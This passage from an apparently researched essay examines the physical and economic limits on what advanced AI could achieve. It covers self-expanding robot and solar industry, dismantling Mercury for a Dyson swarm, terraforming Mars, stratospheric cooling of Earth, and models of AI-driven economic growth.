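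Permits also hold up power plants. American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting up. A government could shorten that wait by changing its rules, and Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would therefore have an advantage.

Solar panels can supply the energy for their own expansion, within limits. A panel produces the energy needed to make it in about a year. If all its output went into making more panels, the number would double every 0.69 years, or about eight months. If only a quarter did, because the rest ran mines and factories, doubling would take 2.8 years. Wear matters less when growth is fast. If a fifth of the robots wear out each year, a fleet that doubles yearly has to build about 20 per cent more robots than it would without wear. A fleet growing by only 5 per cent a year would have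 to build five times as many as it would without wear.

None of these obstacles makes yearly doubling impossible, but all of them would have to be overcome at about the same time. Doubling every two to five years is much easier to defend, and would take the world from one million robots to ten billion in roughly 26 to 65 years. Advanced AI could shorten that time by finding substitutes for scarce parts and planning construction better. Nobody has tested how much time this would save across a whole economy.

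### Heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which barely affects the climate directly. Fewer than seven doublings would raise that a hundredfold, to about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the extra heat that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap. That would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, even if the energy came from clean fusion reactors.

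Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have become heat anyway, though dark panels over bright desert do absorb some extra. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about the power of a human body. But because of losses in the air and in the panels, generating that much power would mean covering around half the planet's surface, which is more than all its land.

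Ten billion robots would need much less land. At 100 watts each, they would use one trillion watts, a twentieth of present energy use, though the industry supporting them would use far more. Forethought also says energy use could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times. The upper figure equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Even the lower figure would make the planet far too hot if the energy came from nuclear power or from collectors in space. An industry that kept doubling would therefore soon have to use much less energy for each product or move off the Earth.

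### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examined whether a civilisation could use such an industry to send probes to other galaxies. They proposed taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which would power the launches.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the surface and launch material into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which lets the machines launch more material. The plan assumes that a third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power, and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material. It also assumes that half of Mercury's material is good enough for collectors, and that each batch takes five years to process and put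 into orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, averaging about seven months each. This is possible despite the five-year delay because, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square metre of collector provides enough energy in a year to launch the material for about 135 more. Even if that energy return were a hundred times lower, the doubling time would only roughly triple.

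The calculation depends heavily on full automation. It counts the energy needed to lift and process the rock, but not the time needed to build the mines, furnaces and launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do anything people can, without human help, including making more machines. As support, they cite NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory, which was never built. If the machinery took five years to double, the project would take about 275 years, which is still a short time for taking a planet apart. They say the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works.

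Waste heat is a more serious problem for the schedule. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman points out that the swarm would eventually send much of the Sun's power to Mercury, a small planet. If all of that power became heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 °C to radiate it away, but the rock melts at around 1,700 °C. If half the power went into lifting material and the surface stayed just below its melting point, removing the whole planet would take about 850 years. If only a tenth of the power went into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it would take about nine times as long.

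A thinner swarm would avoid much of the heat problem. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for collectors half a millimetre thick in their figures, but they expect most of the surface to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the whole swarm needed only 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, the lifting would take about 1.7 per cent of the energy, and the 850 years would shrink to about 14. Builders could also mine asteroids, which are spread out and lose heat more easily. So the heat limit rules out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but not building a Dyson swarm. Either version would still need to start with an automatic mine on Mercury, where no spacecraft has yet made a soft landing.

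## Changing the climate of a planet

Terraforming means changing a planet's temperature and air so that life from Earth can live there in the open. Most proposals concern Mars, which has plenty of water ice and a day about as long as Earth's. No known law of physics rules it out, but the amount of work depends on the goal. Warming Mars enough to melt some of its ice in summer might take a few million tonnes of manufactured particles a year, which a large industry could supply. Making the air breathable would take about 800 trillion tonnes of oxygen. With advanced AI, the warming might happen within decades if the particles stay aloft long enough, but producing breathable air would almost certainly take much longer.

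### Four different goals

*Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026) separates four goals and works out what each would need. Atmospheric pressure on Mars now averages 6.1 millibars, compared with about 1,013 at sea level on Earth.

| Goal | Pressure in millibars | Gas in the whole atmosphere | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water that returns regularly in some places | Just over 6.1 | 2.4 × 10^16 kg, about as now | Local heat, and evaporation |
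| Crops under cover | 100 to 300 inside | No change outside | Building and covering the area |
| Going outdoors without a pressure suit | At least 63 | 2.4 × 10^17 kg | Finding the gas |
| Breathable air like Earth's | About 210 of oxygen and 500 of nitrogen | 2.7 × 10^18 kg | Gas and energy |

The pressure in the Martian lowlands is already high enough for liquid water, but the ground is too cold and the air is so dry that any meltwater soon evaporates or freezes. If the pressure rose to 63 millibars, water would no longer boil at body temperature, so people could go outside without a pressure suit, though they would still need an oxygen supply. Someone who promises a terraformed Mars this century may mean only a planet with meltwater and greenhouses.

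### Why Martian carbon dioxide is not enough

An old hope was to warm Mars by releasing the carbon dioxide frozen at its poles and trapped in its soil, which would warm the planet as it does the Earth. Turyshev uses 20 millibars as a representative figure for the accessible carbon dioxide. Climate models suggest that this would warm Mars by less than 10 °C. Getting close to the melting point of ice would take about 1,000 millibars.

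Carbon dioxide also blocks only part of the infrared radiation through which Mars loses heat. It absorbs strongly only at wavelengths around 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and much of the rest escapes at around 10 and 22 micrometres. Artificial gases containing fluorine could absorb radiation at those wavelengths, but making enough of them would take about 100 billion tonnes of fluorine, which is scarce on Mars.

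Mirrors in orbit could add sunlight instead. The extra energy they would have to supply to each square metre of the planet is

extra energy = *σ* × (*T*₂⁴ − *T*₁⁴)

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the old and new temperatures in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and *σ* is a constant of nature. Mars averages about 210 kelvin, or −63 °C. Warming it by 30 degrees in this way takes 78 watts per square metre, and warming it by 60 takes 191. For the larger figure, Turyshev calculates a mirror area of about 70 million square kilometres, half the surface of Mars. If each mirror covered 10,000 square metres and lasted 30 years, somebody would have to replace about seven of them every second.

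Mirrors make more sense for small areas. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 750 square kilometres of mirror could double the sunlight on a circle two kilometres wide. It puts the cost at about $3.5 billion, if the price of a launch to Earth orbit falls to roughly a tenth of what companies now advertise.

### Metal rods that trap heat

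The most promising way to warm the whole of Mars is to add particles of the right size to its air. *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite and colleagues, 2024) studied aluminium or iron rods about 9 micrometres long and a sixtieth as wide. A metal rod interacts strongly with waves about twice its own length, much as a radio aerial does. The rods would therefore absorb and scatter infrared at wavelengths that carbon dioxide lets through, and send part of it back to the ground. Most sunlight would still reach the surface because its wavelengths are much shorter. Natural Martian dust has the wrong shape and composition for this, and it cools the surface by day.

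In Ansari and colleagues' three-dimensional climate model, 160 milligrams of rods above each square metre warmed Mars by about 30 °C, enough for summer meltwater in places with shallow ice. A simpler model gave a similar result. Weight for weight, the rods were more than 5,000 times as effective as the best artificial gases.

Across the whole planet, 160 milligrams per square metre comes to about 23 million tonnes. The rods slowly fall out, so factories would have to keep replacing them:

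supply per year = mass in the air / average lifetime in years

Ansari and colleagues assumed a lifetime of ten years and arrived at 30 litres of metal a second. For aluminium, that is 81 kilograms a second, or about 2.6 million tonnes a year, roughly what the United Arab Emirates produces. Producing that much on Mars would mean digging up some 20 million cubic metres of soil a year.

The ten-year lifetime is the weakest part of the estimate, and Ansari and colleagues call it a major uncertainty. Nobody has measured how long such particles would last in Martian air. Dust from the planet's global storms clears in about three months, and particles high in Earth's stratosphere last about a year. If the rods also lasted one year, the factories would need to make ten times as many.

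In more recent modelling, Kite and colleagues report that releasing 60 litres of aluminium a second could warm Mars by more than 35 °C, even if the metal stayed in the air for only a year. That is about 5 million tonnes a year, so far less metal would need to be in the air at any time than in the earlier study. Researchers at Northwestern University have also made small batches of metal ribbons and found that they absorb infrared as predicted.

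The remaining worry is that the particles will clump, which would make them fall faster and might make them trap less heat. Ansari and colleagues estimated that the rods would take about six years to clump. Kite and colleagues estimated weeks, or months to years if natural dust carries enough electric charge to repel the rods. In simulations, small clumps of about ten rods still trap heat. If tests show that the particles last less than half a year, Kite and colleagues would give up on using them to warm the whole planet.

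### A simulation that made Mars colder

In October 2026 a simulation appeared to contradict all this. *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* (Landefeld and Lesch, 2026) modelled a single release of aluminium nanoparticles into the Martian atmosphere. Over the following Martian year the surface averaged 3.09 °C colder than in a comparison run without them. More carbon dioxide froze onto the ground, which lowered the air pressure by 12 per cent, and nearly all the water vapour disappeared.

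But Landefeld and Lesch tested a different plan. In their run with nanoparticles, they removed all the natural dust and then let the nanoparticles settle. On average, the air then contained less material that could absorb and scatter radiation than the ordinary dusty atmosphere does. Their account of the settling also implies that the particles were about 10 nanometres in radius, far smaller than Ansari's rods, so they may not have trapped heat in the same way.

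Landefeld and Lesch also placed a bright sheet of ice in the Hellas Basin, a huge depression in the southern hemisphere, to see whether the particles could overcome its cooling effect. This made the test harder, but the ice was in both runs, so it cannot by itself explain why one was colder. They say they can't fully separate the causes, and that the simulation shows neither success nor outright failure.

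The result is evidence that a single dose could not keep Mars warm without further help, which Kite and colleagues already assume. Mars has no ocean to store heat, so its surface responds to a change in the energy balance in less than a year. That would make early experiments easy to stop, but people who came to depend on a warm Mars would have to keep the factories running.

### The weight of breathable air

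Particles could warm Mars without adding much to its air. To thicken the air, people would need gas, and the amount follows from the fact that pressure is the weight of the air above each square metre:

mass of air = surface area × pressure / gravity

Mars has a surface area of 1.44 × 10^14 square metres, and its gravity is 3.71 metres per second squared. One millibar is 100 newtons per square metre, so each millibar of atmospheric pressure requires 3.89 × 10^15 kilograms of gas, or nearly four trillion tonnes. Because Mars has weaker gravity than Earth, it needs more than two and a half times as much gas above each square metre to produce the same pressure.

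Earth's air contains about 210 millibars of oxygen. To match that, Mars would need 8.2 × 10^17 kilograms. The obvious source is water, and separating a kilogram of oxygen from water takes at least 14.8 million joules, however good the equipment, so the total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 joules. Turyshev spreads this over 1,000 years and gets an average power of about 400 trillion watts, about 19 times humanity's total power use today. Production would have to reach 820 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, about eight times the weight of all the materials people now extract on Earth annually. At five US cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $170 trillion a year, more than the world economy's current annual output.

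These are minimum figures. Real equipment wastes energy, and the ground would take back some of the oxygen because Martian rock is rich in iron that has not fully rusted. Turyshev calculates that the iron in the top 100 metres could absorb as much oxygen as the whole new atmosphere would contain, though it is unclear how deep the oxygen would reach.

Splitting the water would also leave about 10^17 kilograms of hydrogen, which must not recombine with the oxygen. Some would escape into space, but even if a tenth of the air were hydrogen, at most about 12 tonnes would escape each second on Turyshev's figures. At that rate, losing it all would take about 270,000 years, and oxygen mixed with that much hydrogen can explode. Most of the hydrogen would therefore have to combine with something else, such as carbon, iron or sulphate. *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming* (Stork and DeBenedictis,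 2025), a briefing for a research workshop, lists a shortage of suitable materials as a potential "showstopper".

Nitrogen is even harder to find. It makes up most of Earth's air and makes fires less fierce. On Mars, 500 millibars of it would weigh 1.9 × 10^18 kilograms. To get that much from the top 100 metres of ground, the soil would have to be nearly 7 per cent nitrogen. The Martian soil tested so far contains only about 0.01 to 0.03 per cent nitrate, which is mostly oxygen. Asteroids contain some of the necessary gases, but Kite and colleagues calculate that diverting enough asteroids to thicken today's Martian air by a tenth within 35 years would take about half of humanity's present energy use. Importing the nitrogen would require moving more than 700 times as much gas.

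### Could people manage with thinner air?

Leaving out the nitrogen and settling for less oxygen would make the task smaller. In *The case for Mars terraforming research* (2025), DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues proposed an atmosphere with 100 millibars of oxygen, which would halve the amount of oxygen needed. Stork and DeBenedictis suggest 150 millibars.

The lower target, 100 millibars of pure oxygen, looks too low to breathe. The body moistens every breath, and at body temperature the water vapour takes up 63 millibars whatever the pressure outside. That leaves 37 millibars of oxygen in the airways. Climbers on the summit of Everest get about 57, which is close to the limit of survival. The 150-millibar version leaves 87, about the same as on the summit of Kilimanjaro. Healthy people can manage that for a while, but it would be a poor environment for raising children.

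People would need about 190 millibars of pure oxygen to be as comfortable as in a town 3,000 metres up. Leaving out nitrogen would therefore remove the largest part of the gas needed but save little oxygen, and engineers would have to find another way to limit fires.

### Letting living things make the oxygen

Photosynthesis could supply the energy from sunlight. DeBenedictis and colleagues describe a plan in three phases, and think the first, warming the planet by about 30 °C, could happen well within this century. People would then release hardy microbes, probably engineered ones, into the warmest and wettest places. Over a much longer period, algae and plants would add oxygen until complex plants and perhaps trees could grow.

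The first microbes would have to cope with cold, thin air, strong ultraviolet light, very salty water and toxic salts called perchlorates. DeBenedictis and colleagues point to, for each of these stresses, species that can handle it. One grows at −12 °C, and another at a pressure of 7 millibars. But Kite and colleagues note that no known species can grow in open Martian soil, where all these stresses occur at once. This problem suits advanced AI because biologists can test microbes in Mars-like chambers on Earth and get results in days or weeks.

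It is much harder to speed up the build-up of oxygen. Plants release oxygen as they grow, but when they rot, microbes use nearly all of it up again. Only the plant matter that escapes decay leaves a lasting surplus. If *β* is the share that escapes, and all of Mars is as productive as the average square metre of Earth, Turyshev's estimate for 210 millibars is

time ≈ 10,000 years / *β*

On Earth *β*, the fraction of growth that escapes decay, is roughly one in a thousand, and at that rate the process would take ten million years. Stork and DeBenedictis give 10,000 years for their 150 millibars, which by Turyshev's formula would require about 70 per cent of everything that grew to escape decay. No ecosystem on Earth preserves that much, though settlers might manage it by burying harvests in frozen ground.

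Carbon could also run out. Plants normally lock away one atom of carbon for each molecule of oxygen they leave behind, so using up 20 millibars of carbon dioxide would add only about 15 millibars of oxygen. The rest of the oxygen would depend on carbon from rocks, or on microbes that pass the leftover hydrogen to iron or sulphate instead of to carbon.

### Covering the ground instead

Paraterraforming means making covered regions of a planet habitable without changing its whole atmosphere. It needs far less gas than an open atmosphere, which extends many kilometres above the few metres that people use. Turyshev calculates that air at 500 millibars under a ceiling three metres high would weigh about 6,400 times less than an open atmosphere over the same ground. One square kilometre would need about 2,100 tonnes of air. Half a megawatt of power could produce the oxygen for it in about a year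 if the equipment wasted no energy.

The roof then becomes the main problem. Air at 500 millibars would push up on each square metre with a force equal to the weight of 13 tonnes of rock on Mars, so builders would have to anchor the roof with cables or bury it. Many crops could grow at 100 millibars, which would cut the load to about two and a half tonnes. Turyshev also lists punctures and repairs among the main burdens.

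Microbes need even less protection. A three-centimetre layer of silica aerogel, a very light and transparent insulator, can warm the ground under it by more than 60 °C. Shipping enough for a square kilometre would cost about $6 billion, according to Kite and colleagues, even if freight to Mars becomes 50 times cheaper. A Martian factory with a megawatt of solar power might make about a third of a square kilometre a year, though nobody has worked out how to dry the aerogel there. Another idea is to grow algae under sheets of bioplastic and use the algae to make more sheets. Researchers have tested several of the steps in a laboratory but not the whole cycle.

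DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate that photosynthesis or electricity could fill domes 100 metres tall with oxygen in one or two years. Turyshev considers such regional projects difficult but plausible, and recommends "area first, atmosphere later".

### Which numbers could intelligence change?

| Quantity | Present estimate | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas for each millibar | 3.89 × 10^15 kg | Nothing, since it depends only on the planet's size and gravity |
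| Energy to get 210 millibars of oxygen from water | At least 1.2 × 10^25 joules | Nothing, though better equipment could come closer to the minimum |
| Time to make that oxygen | 1,000 years at about 0.4 petawatts | A larger industry |
| Metal for 30 to 35 °C of warming | 2.6 to 5 million tonnes a year | Better particles that stay up longer |
| Cost of that warming | Very roughly $0.1 billion to $19 billion a year per degree | Cheaper transport and longer-lasting particles |

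Kite and colleagues estimated the range of costs for particles made from the carbon in Martian air. Their central figure is $0.55 billion a year for each degree of warming, or about $19 billion a year for 35 degrees. It assumes that companies can land cargo on Mars for $2,000 a kilogram. At the price they now advertise, $100,000 a kilogram, the same 35 degrees would cost about $650 billion a year. If the particles lasted five years instead of one, the central figure would fall to a fifth of its value.

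A better designer could therefore make a huge difference to warming. The carbon particles would need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a handful of large power stations produce, and around 200,000 processing units totalling 180,000 tonnes. The factories would also have to run with very little human help, because radio signals can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars. AI that reliably directed robots would remove that difficulty. The weather on a warmed Mars would still be chaotic, but operators would only need to control the average climate, and could adjust the supply of particles over time.

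Tests on Mars would still be slow because good opportunities to launch come only every 26 months. Five rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, would take about nine years plus the final journey and test. A clever experimenter might need only two rounds, or learn more from wind tunnels on Earth. Kite and colleagues propose starting by releasing about 100 grams of particles on Mars, which would give the first real evidence of how they behave in its air.

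Making breathable air depends much more on the size of industry than on the quality of the design. Growing from one gigawatt to one petawatt is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. That takes 20 years if industry doubles every year and 100 years if it doubles every five. Making the oxygen with a petawatt would then take another 380 years, even with perfect equipment.

An even larger industry, with 20 petawatts of power, could finish in about 38 years if it used half of that power to make oxygen and hydrogen. The other half would become heat, around 70 watts for each square metre of Mars, and would warm the planet by nearly 30 °C. The energy requirement alone therefore does not rule out breathable air within a century or two. But the project would use 1,000 times as much energy as humanity does now. Mars doesn't receive enough sunlight for solar panels on the ground to supply it,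 so the power would have to come from reactors or from collectors in space.

Turyshev therefore finds no credible way to give Mars an open, breathable atmosphere with the known gas and the industry we can expect this century. Self-expanding industry would change the assumption about industry, but it would not supply the missing nitrogen or dispose of the hydrogen. Kite and colleagues, who are much keener on warming Mars, also say no known technology could make its air breathable quickly.

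Microbes may already live on Mars, perhaps deep underground, and life from Earth could displace them or make them impossible to identify. Kite and colleagues report general agreement that the search for Martian life should come before any attempt to terraform the planet. A large-scale change to the climate would almost certainly also require international agreement, although there are currently no people on Mars whom it could harm.

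### Cooling the Earth

People could change the Earth's climate much sooner. The best-known proposal is to put reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into droplets that reflected sunlight, and the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft could produce a similar effect by releasing the gas every year.

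The physics of cooling the Earth is the reverse of the plan for Mars, where the particles would let sunlight in and trap heat. One degree of cooling also means changing the Earth's energy balance by only one or two watts per square metre, compared with about 78 for 30 degrees of warming on Mars.

The technology is also nearly ready. In 2025 Alistair Duffey and colleagues calculated that modified versions of existing large jets could cool the world by about 0.6 °C by releasing 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year over high latitudes, at a height of about 13 kilometres. Purpose-built aircraft could fly higher and use much less gas for the same cooling, but would take about ten years to develop. Wake Smith estimated in 2020 that such a programme would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming it prevented. That is a small fraction of what warming Mars would cost at today's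 freight prices, and about one ten-thousandth of the yearly cost of the electricity needed to make oxygen on Mars.

AI could improve the particles proposed for reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Sulphate droplets speed up reactions that destroy ozone, and they heat the stratosphere, so researchers have studied solids such as chalk and titanium dioxide instead. Miranda Hack and colleagues at Columbia University warned in 2025 that these solids tend to clump together, which makes them reflect less sunlight. A designer who found a way to prevent clumping in particles for Mars might be able to prevent it on Earth too.

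Side effects on rainfall would be harder to establish. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall typically varies by 15 per cent either side of its average, and the particles reduce that average by 5 per cent. The formula for the size of a drug trial, with years in place of patients, gives 16 × (15/5)², or 144, years of records before the change and another 144 after it. Scientists can reduce that number by combining regions and allowing for known causes of variation such as El Niño, and advanced AI would presumably reduce it further. But if farmers suffered a drought in the third year, their government would want to know at once whether the particles were to blame, and there might be no way to tell.

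Where the aircraft fly also matters. Jim Haywood and colleagues found in 2013 that large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere preceded three of the four driest summers of the past century in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A country that released particles only in the north to cool itself might cause a drought in the Sahel. Spreading them evenly between the hemispheres should reduce this risk, but that takes coordination.

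The programme would also be difficult to stop once it had begun. The droplets fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a war or a change of government suddenly ended a large programme, most of the warming it had been preventing could return within about a decade, much faster than farmers and wildlife could adapt. The droplets would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic either.

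Governments have made little progress on who should decide. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland withdrew its proposal for a group of experts to study the subject after governments failed to agree on it. Some African governments want an agreement never to use the technology. Meanwhile, Britain's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million in 2025 to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a private company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million. With a better climate model, governments could predict more accurately how each choice would affect each country. They would still have to agree on a temperature and on how much to pay countries that preferred a different one.

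## The promised growth and higher living standards

Most people who expect cures, new materials and robot-built industry also expect the world to become rich. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, the economy could in principle grow several times faster than any large country's ever has. The gains would be large but limited if AI could only do the thinking, because people would still have to build houses, nurse patients and lay cables. Economists and AI developers disagree mainly about how long AI would be limited to thinking before AI and robots could do nearly all work.

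### What the optimists forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described annual growth of 20 per cent across the developing world as a dream scenario. Half would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of technologies that AI had accelerated. He thought this could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years, though he was hopeful rather than confident.

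Average income is roughly $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $13,000 in China. If sub-Saharan Africa's economy grew by 20 per cent a year, its average income would reach China's current level in about ten years, or twelve if its population grew by 2.5 per cent a year. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, the best long run of any large economy. It did so partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had.

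In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. On an unchanged income, people could then buy 41 per cent more of these each year. In 2025 he wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Hassabis speaks of "radical abundance", and told the Guardian in 2025 that the change AI brings could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Neither explained how he arrived at his figures.

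Some researchers have tried to estimate how fast the economy would grow under full automation. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double the world economy every 2.6 years. He thought it had at least a one in ten chance of happening this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found such growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they thought high confidence in it was unjustified.

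### Why growth might feed on itself

In today's economy, a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon has idle machines. To double its output it needs twice as many workers too, and a country can't produce adults by investing more. If AI and robots could do the work, investment would pay for more workers as well as more machines. Output would then rise in proportion to investment, and

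growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use round figures for the American economy that show how much investment 30 per cent annual growth would require. Capital is worth about two and a half years of output, so each dollar of it produces 40 cents a year. A fifth of output goes into investment, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Growth would then be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent, an ordinary rate. To reach 30 per cent, the economy would have to reinvest nearly 88 per cent of its output, leaving people very little to consume.

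Explosive growth without such sacrifice therefore needs better technology as well as more machines. Suppose new designs let each dollar of capital produce 80 cents of output a year. The same investment would then give annual growth of 11 per cent, and reinvesting 44 per cent of output would give 30 per cent. AI could supply those designs, since a richer economy could run more AI researchers, whose ideas would make it richer still. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by every factory at once.

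Supporters of this argument point out that growth has accelerated before. World output grew by about a third of 1 per cent a year between 1500 and 1820, and by 3 to 5 per cent a year for much of the later twentieth century. For most of history, more food supported more people, who came up with more inventions. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, and AI workers could restore it.

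However, new ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity was falling in computing, farming and medicine, so each advance took more researchers than the last. Growth accelerates only if the number of AI systems doing research rises fast enough to offset this decline.

### The weakest link

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, accepts that AI may be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects its effect on growth to build up slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his case. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric power, cars, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none changed the long-run rate. Desktop computers are now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of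 the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has risen far less.

Jones attributes this to weak links, the steps in production that are hardest to improve. They hold back a whole economy much as Amodei's limiting factors hold back a project. One version of this idea, the O-ring theory, is named after the rubber seal whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

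A small model shows how a weak link limits growth. Let *K* be physical capacity, meaning everything that acts on the world, including machines, buildings and human hands. Let *I* be intelligence, which decides how to use it. Suppose output is

*Y* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*I*)

With *K* = *I* = 1, output is 1. Doubling intelligence raises it to 1.33, and multiplying intelligence by ten raises it to 1.82. With unlimited intelligence, 1/*I* falls to zero and output reaches 2, which is only double what the same factories and workers produced at the start.

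The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu build a fuller model around the same idea in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They wrote it to turn the disagreement between their fields into one about measurable numbers. In one of their examples, AI could greatly improve a school's teaching materials, but children would still need a classroom and someone to manage it. Many children learned less when they lost those during the pandemic.

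Doubling output would still be a huge gain. If it took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth during that time. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which physical capacity expanded.

### How the ceiling moves

The ceiling of 2 comes from an assumption about how easily one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At zero, producers need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of either can make up for having almost none of the other. When *σ* is below 1 and the two ingredients start out equally important, the highest possible output is 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)). The formula above has *σ* = 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 2.

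| Elasticity *σ* | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

AI could therefore make the economy twice as large if *σ* is 0.5 or hundreds of times as large if *σ* is 0.9, and people disagree about which value is right.

The ceiling also rises if AI expands *K*. Once intelligence is unlimited, output is 2*K*, so doubling physical capacity doubles output. If robots can build that capacity without human labour, the growth equation applies again, with each unit of capital producing twice as much as before. On the American figures, growth would rise from 3 to 11 per cent a year and stay there until something else ran short. The size of this lasting increase would depend on how fast self-expanding industry could double.

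So the weak-link argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects explosive growth from software alone, but a much weaker one to those who expect AI to produce capable robots within a few years, because it doesn't show how long physical work will remain the weak link.

### What evidence exists

Nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence substitutes for physical capacity. Kording and Marinescu borrow a value of 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute machines for workers, reasoning that machines are more like physical capacity and workers more like intelligence. The match is loose, since many factory workers mainly provide physical labor. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, partly because that is the average in a review of many such studies.

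The best evidence for a low value comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, firms should be spending an ever larger share of their income on it. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. Similarly, in the small model, a tenfold increase in intelligence reduces its share of income from half to 9 per cent, because it becomes so cheap.

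But computers could do only certain tasks, and people had to do the rest. An AI that could do any mental task, and direct robots in physical ones, might substitute for far more human labor. Substitution also tends to become easier with time. A factory can't replace its workers with machines overnight, but over decades people redesign the whole process, as when engineers replace some crash tests with simulations. Kording and Marinescu allow for this, noting that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones.

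Price trends suggest that thinking will be automated well before physical work. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months. The price of industrial robots fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every thirteen years. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined walking and grasping over millions of years, but had almost no time to shape the ability to do algebra.

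Jones and Tonetti calculate how much the gains from AI depend on *σ*. If AI did all the work that today's software does, infinitely well, American output would rise by about 2 per cent when *σ* is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent when it is 0.3. If AI were infinitely productive in all mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19 per cent with *σ* at 0.3, by 50 per cent at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75. Even if machines did 95 per cent of all tasks infinitely well, output would rise less than fourfold with *σ* at 0.3, so most of the gain would come from automating the last few tasks.

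### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under two assumptions. In the first, automation continues as it has across American business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 per cent of tasks always needed a person, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, about half a per cent a year.

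Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real, since they leave out land, energy and the finite time Ord would insist on for each round of improvement. They are still useful for showing what separates the two futures. Jones and Tonetti summarise all the feedback from output to ideas and back in one number, *Φ*. When *Φ* is below 1, growth settles at

long-run growth = *Φ* × *n* / (1 − *Φ*)

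where *n* is population growth, which they set at 1 per cent. If *Φ* is 0.8, growth settles at 4 per cent, and if it is 0.9, at 9 per cent. At 1 or above, growth never settles. They estimate 0.95 for American business as a whole, which implies 19 per cent a year in the very long run, and 2.06 for the computer industry.

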